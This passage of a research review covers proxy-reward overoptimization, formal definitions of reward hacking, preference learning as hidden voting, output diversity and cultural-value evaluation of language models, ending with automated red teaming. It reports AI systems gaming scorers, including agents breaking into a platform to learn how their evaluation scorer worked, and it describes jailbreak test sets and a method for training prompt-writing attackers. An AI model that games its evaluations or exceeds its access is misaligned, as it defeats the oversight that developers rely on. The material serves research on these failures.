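The simplest possible explanation is noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent random error, and the true reward and the error each follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If the true reward has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings only 0.75 points of true reward on average. The true reward still rises, so this kind of noise can explain why it gains less than the proxy, but not why it would fall.

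Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They liken this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because in both cases the proxy omits something relevant. But in that model, the robot cuts an attribute the proxy omits because doing so frees resources for the proxy. A reward model may score very long answers wrongly only because its training data contained none, without any competition for resources.

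In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, every answer has an independent random reward, and attributes don't compete. The gain is limited because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. This explains the ceiling, but it doesn't explain the fall in true reward either. The proxy in their proof scores each answer by its average true reward given the data, so raising the expected score always raises the expected true reward by the same amount. The true reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some of the answers that optimization finds.

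The synthetic setup also leaves out errors in human judgement, which affect every real system. A gold model's score is correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and their judgements can conflict. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

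### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

The theory of incomplete objectives is one of several accounts of how proxies fail. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still omits the kitchen, provided the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean.

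The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. This holds even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But if the robot has a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

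Their result covers any error in a proxy, even wrong weights on attributes the proxy includes, and it needs no assumptions about resources. But it establishes much less about harm. Suppose an owner values three rooms equally, but the proxy gives 3 points for cleaning the attic and 1 for each of the other two rooms. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together. A robot with enough battery to clean all three rooms will still do what the owner wants. If its battery lasts only long enough for the attic or for the other two rooms, it will clean the attic, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model adds this kind of resource limit, which turns a possible failure into an actual one.

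### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that designers choose proxies that correlate with their actual goal. A designer who wants self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute might reward average speed, because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. In a simulator, cars trained on this proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

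The definition captures this by comparing the system with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Even a proxy that omits nothing may fail, because the correlation can break down once the system behaves in ways that the base policy did not.

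Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close to the base policy limits the damage:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the new policy distributes its time over situations and actions compared with the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound falls to $-0.25$ and no longer guarantees an improvement.

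The researchers compared a penalty based on this bound with the usual one, which depends only on how the policy chooses actions in each situation. The table gives the median true reward, with each penalty set to the strength that worked best.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | New penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | $-2.28$ | $-57.38$ | $-1.33$ | $-1.15$ | $-0.93$ |
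| Pandemic | $-12.26$ | $-29.57$ | $-12.20$ | $-11.17$ | $-2.65$ |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | $-72.6$ | $-599.0$ | $-73.4$ | $-47.6$ | $-43.4$ |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five tasks. The glucose task shows why the usual penalty can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions similar to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, caution limited the gains, and even with the new penalty the policy missed most of the possible improvement.

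Two of these tasks closely resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage restrictions cause, and the glucose proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. However, researchers built these proxies to study reward hacking, so the results show that the mechanism can operate in a detailed simulator, but not how often it operates elsewhere.

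### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes cases in which leading models got high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup instead of solving the problem. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July seemed to have done so mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

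Outsiders usually can't retrain such models to find out what caused the behaviour. The 2026 study *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* therefore used smaller tasks, converting the nine AI Safety Gridworlds of 2017 into text. Five have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but no goal. The researchers ran each of four models for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

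In one world, a shortcut crosses a square that the designer wants the agent to avoid, but the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. All four models preferred the shortcut with or without the supervisor, so they don't seem to have been exploiting the supervisor's absence. In another world, a model scored well on safety by accident, because it mistook the square that could shut it down for something to collect and walked onto it.

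These models had received no training on the tasks, so their scores don't measure the effect of optimization. To test that effect, the researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 on the observed reward and about 25 on the hidden reward in the supervisor world. The hidden reward was lower than the observed reward, but it had risen during training, whereas the theory predicts that it will fall.

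The boat race fits the theory even less well. The designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, but the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off one arrow, for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. An untrained Qwen3 model that completed laps had earned an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden reward of 48.42. Because the two behaviours earn similar observed rewards, the models didn't have to give up laps to score well. They found the arrow shortcut first and never tried anything else. Rewarding them for more random output did not prevent this. In the supervisor world, the researchers also tried more detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer memory, but the model still settled on the shortcut.

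Poor search can cause failures even when the proxy is perfect. On an island where the observed and hidden rewards were identical, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the episode quickly, which lost them fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. Poor search explains this failure without any change to the objective, and a better optimizer would have avoided it.

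### Errors that do no harm

If the path of training matters this much, the size of a proxy's errors may be a poor guide to their effect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In its simplest version, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

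$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. An error on a very unlikely answer therefore has almost no effect at first. Overrating a bad answer also does little harm if its reward stays below the average, because training still makes it less likely.

Some errors in a proxy reward help training. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer worth 0 with a probability of 70%, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with 29% and an excellent one worth 1 with 1%. The average reward is 0.155, and training raises the model's score for the mediocre answer about 12 times as fast as its score for the excellent one. The model can then keep giving mostly mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's score rises.

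These results assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network. Shang and colleagues also developed measures of reward model quality that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures typically predicted a trained language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but their predictions were sometimes still weak.

The analysis is consistent with the theory of overoptimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually optimizes its proxy to the limit, by whatever path, whereas Shang and colleagues study what happens before that limit is reached. Their guarantee that unlikely answers are harmless also weakens over time, because it covers only answers whose initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training continues. An error that has no effect early in training may therefore matter later.

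### Which failures fit the theory?

The theory's mechanism is at work only if harming something the proxy omits makes a higher proxy score possible. The supervisor world meets this condition because crossing the forbidden square saves steps, and each step lowers the score. The pandemic and glucose tasks meet it too. The blocked on-ramps are similar, except that the proxy does count every car's speed. The system can still speed up highway traffic by making some drivers wait.

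Exploitable graders better explain the cases in METR's 2025 report, because a program that alters its own test raises its score without producing more of anything the test was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this tampering from three other behaviours: exaggerating surface features such as length or politeness, fabricating reasoning, and exploiting a judge's biases. It attributes all four to compressing complicated human goals into a simple score. This claim is broader than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and it would cover the boat race, where two very different behaviours earn nearly the same reward. But it covers so much that finding another case of reward hacking does little to test it.

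The measured curves for language models don't show whether these systems fail in the way the theory predicts. Gold reward might fall because making answers longer and more flattering left less room for accuracy, as the resource model suggests, or because the proxy gave the wrong scores to answers unlike its training data. Researchers can't use Theorem 2 or Neth's conditions to tell which happened, because both require knowing which attributes the proxy omits and how low they can go. The experiments record one gold score for each answer. To identify the cause, researchers would have to score accuracy, brevity and other qualities separately, and check whether the ones the proxy ignores fall because they compete with the ones it rewards.

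## What goes wrong when the objective is learned from human preferences?

Learning an objective from human preferences saves designers from having to write it down, but it combines many people's judgements into one score, usually by a rule nobody deliberately chose. An answer can get the highest score even when most people prefer another answer to it. A language model trained on these scores can then give the top-scoring answer almost every time, even if a large minority disagreed.

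### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a formula for a good one. In RLHF, developers therefore show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward model $r$ to the choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

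$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the person preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores that answer 2 points lower. If 80% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, the best gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, because the formula then predicts 80%.

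The trained network can also score answers that nobody has compared. Alice would no longer have to put her wishes into numbers, but she could still get the objective wrong. She has to decide whom to ask, what instructions to give them and which answers to show them. If none of the comparisons involve lava, the network has no more evidence about lava than her robot had.

Like inverse reward design, the formula also assumes that a single true reward lies behind all the choices and that people's departures from it are random mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats the people who label the data as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. The learned reward can therefore be wrong before any overoptimization begins.

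### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and Laidlaw at Berkeley and Hadfield-Menell at MIT, studied what the reward model learns when this assumption fails. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the person's identity, if developers pool everyone's labels anonymously; the instruction each person followed, if some judged helpfulness and others judged safety; and even a momentary lapse of attention.

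Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 50. Including it gains the average user $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$ points. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 points higher. The comparisons record which answer each user prefers, but not how strongly.

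### A vote that nobody called

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. With three answers, this gives the same ranking as having each person give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

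Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that A is worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, while B is worth 3 and C is worth 2 to everyone.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Sum | Fitted reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 | 3 |
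| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B and A has twice the average utility. The fitted rewards imply that only 42% prefer A to B. One number per answer can't reproduce all three comparisons, so the fitted rewards only approximate them.

The proof shows that, at the best fit, the win rate the formula predicts for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with an answer's reward, so ranking answers by reward also ranks them by average win rate, which is the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model free to give each answer any score. A real network has to generalize from sparse data, so it may not follow this ranking exactly.

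Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that don't train a separate reward model.

Voting theorists have long known two weaknesses of Borda count that carry over to reward models. One is that voters can gain by lying. If just over a third of the people who favour A pretended to like C more than B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Annotators who understood the rule could do the same.

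The other is sensitivity to near-duplicates. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Adding C to the comparisons makes B the winner, even though everyone ranks C directly below B, as they might rank a clumsy paraphrase of it. Halpern and colleagues warn that, because language models produce many paraphrases, a reward may depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the sample.

### What comparisons can't reveal

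A better voting rule would not solve the whole problem. Suppose A is worth 4 to the first group instead of 10. Nobody's ranking changes, so the comparisons stay the same, but A's average utility falls to 2.4 and B is now the best answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns from anonymous comparisons of this kind can always rank answers by their average utility, even with unlimited data.

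Standard preference learning ranks answers correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That assumption might be reasonable for tired annotators checking arithmetic, but it poorly describes people who disagree about religion.

Differences among queries can cause trouble, as can disagreement among people. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) treats each query as a voter and gives an example with three problem-solving strategies. The strategy with the highest total utility is not the best on any query, and Borda count selects a different one.

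Borda count does have advantages. It favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. It also gives less weight to extreme utilities, which hurts the students who need a grant but offers some protection against a small group with very strong, dangerous wishes. The usual complaint is that the rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may sound like "the safe average" partly because of this rule, and not only because developers trained them to be cautious. This is a prediction from the theory, and other parts of training could produce the same tone.

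*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility people can lose, using the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Each user chooses between options at random, following a Bradley–Terry model based on that user's own utilities, so comparisons carry some information about how strongly users prefer one option to another. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 10$, people could end up with about a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

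RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. When the language model must stay close to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially with $\beta$. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches the limit in both settings. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival. In the example with three answers, it would choose A, which beats each of the others 60% of the time. These results describe worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues assume that the language model can represent whatever policy the method selects.

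Developers can also change the voting rule without noticing. Many collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A would then win with two victories, and the low-income students would still lose.

Another approach is to keep track of who gave each label. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, in a linear model, that RLHF can recover any weighted average of people's preferences if developers weight each label according to who gave it. With anonymous labels, it can recover at most one set of preferences. However, the right weights depend on what each person wants, which the developers are trying to learn. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning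 from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* instead infers a hidden variable for each user and gives different users different rewards.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a smaller change, *distributional preference learning* (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ becomes

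$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement or other hidden context, so it need not shrink as the data grows.

The first test of the method was a toy problem in which the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8 has a utility equal to itself, while a higher number has a utility of either twice itself or zero, with equal probability. The average utility always equals the number, so 1 is the best choice. Ordinary preference learning gave its highest scores to numbers just below 0.8, as the Borda theorem predicts. DPL correctly estimated a wide spread of utilities for numbers above 0.8.

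The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Mixing the two should create hidden context, but most of the harmlessness prompts asked for something harmful, so the objective could be inferred from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

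They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmful answer. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

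| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

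DPL by itself did slightly worse than the standard model on jailbreaks. The improvement came from scoring each answer cautiously, at the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer scores higher on the mean, but at the 1st percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, the safe answer scores about $-1.2$ and the harmful one about $-2.5$.

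The researchers also computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 with helpfulness data, 0.77 with harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their values for the same data differ so much that a single $r^2$ means little without another dataset for comparison.

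The jailbreak results also warrant some caution. The drop from 25.1% to 13.4% is a change from 47 pairs to 25. The researchers strengthened the hidden context by relabelling, and they tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained on them. Risk aversion would probably not have helped the students who needed the Pell Grant, because information that divides users would get a wide spread and therefore an even lower score.

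In a short talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell described detecting hidden context as DPL's main use. A wide spread is a sign that developers should look at the data more closely and perhaps record more of the missing context. This seems a more realistic goal than recovering everyone's true utilities, because DPL learns from the same comparisons as any other method and can't distinguish the two versions of the example in which A was worth 10 or 4 to its supporters.

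### How the penalty for drifting narrows outputs

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to a language model that ignores minorities. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the KL penalty, the usual precaution against drifting too far from the original model. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original, the penalty has two parts:

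$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta H(\pi).$$

The first part, the cross-entropy, penalizes answers that the original model would rarely give. The second, the entropy, rewards variety. Both have the same weight $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ that described users' choices), so developers who lower it to let the model learn more also reduce the reward for variety.

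Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$ to the only alternative. Slocum and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}.$$

They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer $y$, the original model gives both answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the odds in favour of $y$ after training are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The reward model has recorded the 80/20 split correctly, but the trained model almost always gives $y$.

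Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight, $\alpha$. The best policy then satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model in this example gives $y$ 80% of the time, in proportion to the support for $y$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it still gives $y$ 99.9% of the time.

Developers can make a language model's outputs more varied by raising its *temperature*, which evens out the probabilities of the next words or fragments of words. But one odd choice can spoil the rest of the answer. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ in SPL works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising it makes less likely answers more common but keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood. When the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, two sample stories from a DPO model both featured "Dr. Amelia".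 At a temperature of 1.4, one of the model's stories broke down into fragments of computer code. With SPL at a ratio of 2, the stories had varied names and relatives and remained readable.

### Does more variety help?

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B models on HH-RLHF and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every other sampling method on six. Quality still fell when they raised $\alpha$ far enough.

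They also tested whether variety helps with mathematics, where a model that always tries the same approach may never find the right one. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts on two standard sets, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems).

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
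| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

SPL had the best result on the hard problems in both sets, but at different settings, and the setting that won on MATH did worse than plain DPO on GSM8K. Plain DPO won on the medium problems, and was also better on the hard ones when the model had a single attempt. With min-p sampling, which makes high temperatures safer by discarding very unlikely next tokens, DPO was best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

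On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy than before preference training. SPL reversed this, and at sufficiently high ratios the SPL model's confidence was a better guide than the starting model's, while its accuracy was similar to the DPO model's.

The evidence that SPL represents more people's views is weaker. The researchers generated 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. SPL's responses varied more than DPO's, but the researchers didn't compare them with the opinions of any actual population. A model's answers can vary without matching how views are distributed among real people.

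Exact proportionality may not be desirable. People disagree about 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and researchers think much of this disagreement is random error. Where it is, favouring the majority removes mistakes that a proportional model would reproduce. SPL can't distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake, and in tests it worked best somewhere between ordinary training and full proportionality.

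### Do models have cultural values to measure?

To learn whose preferences a finished model reflects, researchers often give it a questionnaire designed for people and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such results are stable, whether a model's views on some issues predict its views on others, and whether a prompt can make it answer like people from a particular country. They used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

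To test stability, they took 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries and changed only the presentation, either reversing the order of the options or asking for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human answer varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. The changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

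They also asked the models to judge 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two culturally opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating shifted its preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Other preferences were steadier. For attitudes to hierarchy, three of the four changes they tried had no statistically significant effect.

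People are also sensitive to how a survey is worded, and the researchers chose their changes partly because similar ones affect human answers. But they compared the effect on models with the differences between countries, not with the effect of the same changes on people. The experiment therefore shows that a small difference between a model's score and a country's score can be an artefact of the questionnaire, but not that models are less consistent than people.

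For the second test, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem lies more with short questionnaires than with language models.

Models did badly when the researchers prompted them to answer as people from a particular country would. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Automatically optimized prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94. If each country's figures average many people's answers while a model picks one option per question, that difference may explain part of the gap. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models it tested gave similar answers for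 every country, close to the middle of the scale on nearly all dimensions, and that these answers differed markedly from the human data.

Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on a study that made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, using a four-point scale with no neutral option, and also found unequal values. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

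This is good evidence that the forced choice affected the result, but it doesn't establish that the model is impartial. Developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer when a question is obviously sensitive, and a bias could still affect decisions when there is no neutral option, such as which patient to treat first. Khan and her colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited and that stable values may exist in narrower circumstances. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as social scientists do, and red-team their own evaluations by looking for small changes that would overturn the result.

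## Why did the group turn to language models and red teaming?

The group probably turned to language models because they were an urgent example of its original problem. Companies were releasing them widely, and nobody could list in advance everything they might do wrong. This explanation is partly inference, because individual papers give reasons for looking for hidden flaws in neural networks but don't explain why the agenda changed as a whole.

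### How the agenda changed

The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list has seven papers from 2022, none of them mainly about language models. Curmei, Haupt and others studied how recommender systems should model people's changing preferences. Christoffersen and Haupt led work on contracts between learning agents, and Yew and Hadfield-Menell wrote about policies for disclosing harms early. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student of Hadfield-Menell's, co-wrote the other four, which were about adversarial attacks and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. The group therefore began searching for hidden flaws while it was also working on recommenders and contracts.

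Three of the ten papers from 2023 are mainly about language models. By 2024 most of the group's papers are, and none from 2024 or 2025 is about recommender systems. Ma led the work on inferring goals from conversation, and Slocum and Khan led the studies of diverse preferences and cultural values. But Casper contributed most to the change. He co-wrote 20 of the 31 papers listed for 2022 to 2025, including the large survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

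The reasons the researchers gave in 2022 apply to any neural network. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a review of more than 300 works on interpretability, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) worried that people were deploying networks without rigorously understanding how they work, and hoped that better tools would help find problems and fix bugs. *Stephen Casper*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his time as a student, describes a similar interest in mostly automated ways to find and fix flaws. Researchers with these aims had an obvious reason to study language models once so many people were using them.

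Hadfield-Menell's descriptions of the group changed too. The profile for his 2022 fellowship mentions alignment problems in groups of AI systems and in pairs of principals and agents, whereas his 2026 page starts with the internals of AI systems. He explains the work on conversation more directly in Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design*, where he says that current systems "jump to conclusions about what you want" and that any realistic system has to cope with goals that change during an interaction.

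Casper has since moved towards policy. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he said he entered the field in 2018 after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2022 and 2023 he began to think that progress on AI risk depended more on governing well than on inventing nearly foolproof technical tools. Half of the eight papers from 2025 on the publication list are about policy, misuse or risk management, which fits his account. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*, he is now an assistant professor of public policy there.

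### Searching without a definition of failure

Red teams can be people who try to make a model behave badly, as in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which published a dataset of 38,961 attacks. They can also be programs, which try far more inputs but need a way to recognize a bad output. Earlier automated methods used a ready-made *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories such as toxic and harmless, or searched for particular phrases.

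In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected that a red team adds little when a program can already recognize the bad text, because developers can use that program to remove such text from the training data or block it before users see it. This somewhat understates the value of knowing what triggers a failure, but it explains why the researchers wanted to start before such a program existed. They described the realistic task as looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

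Alice had the same problem with her robot, because she could not have searched for routes over lava until she knew that lava mattered. Casper and colleagues therefore divide red teaming into three stages and use the first two to work out what counts as a failure.

In the *Explore* stage, the red team collects a varied sample of the model's outputs. A program groups the outputs by the model's latent activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and draws equally from each group. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are about sport and the rest fall evenly into nine other groups. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 900 outputs on sport, whereas equal sampling would take 100 from each group.

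In the *Establish* stage, people read the sample, decide which categories they need and label each output. The researchers add paraphrases to balance the categories and train five classifiers on the result. Unlike a ready-made classifier, these learn from the target model's own outputs.

In the *Exploit* stage, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write prompts for the first. The second model gets more reward when the classifiers are more confident that the first model's output is bad. Another term in the reward favours prompts that differ from one another, because models trained this way otherwise tend to repeat a single successful trick.

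Casper and colleagues describe their method as a form of RLHF with an unusually open-ended feedback step. The classifiers are a proxy objective for the prompt writer. If they misclassify strange text as a failure, the prompt writer can get a high reward by eliciting strange text, just as Alice's robot could score well on a square that one of its sensors misread.

### A test with toxic text

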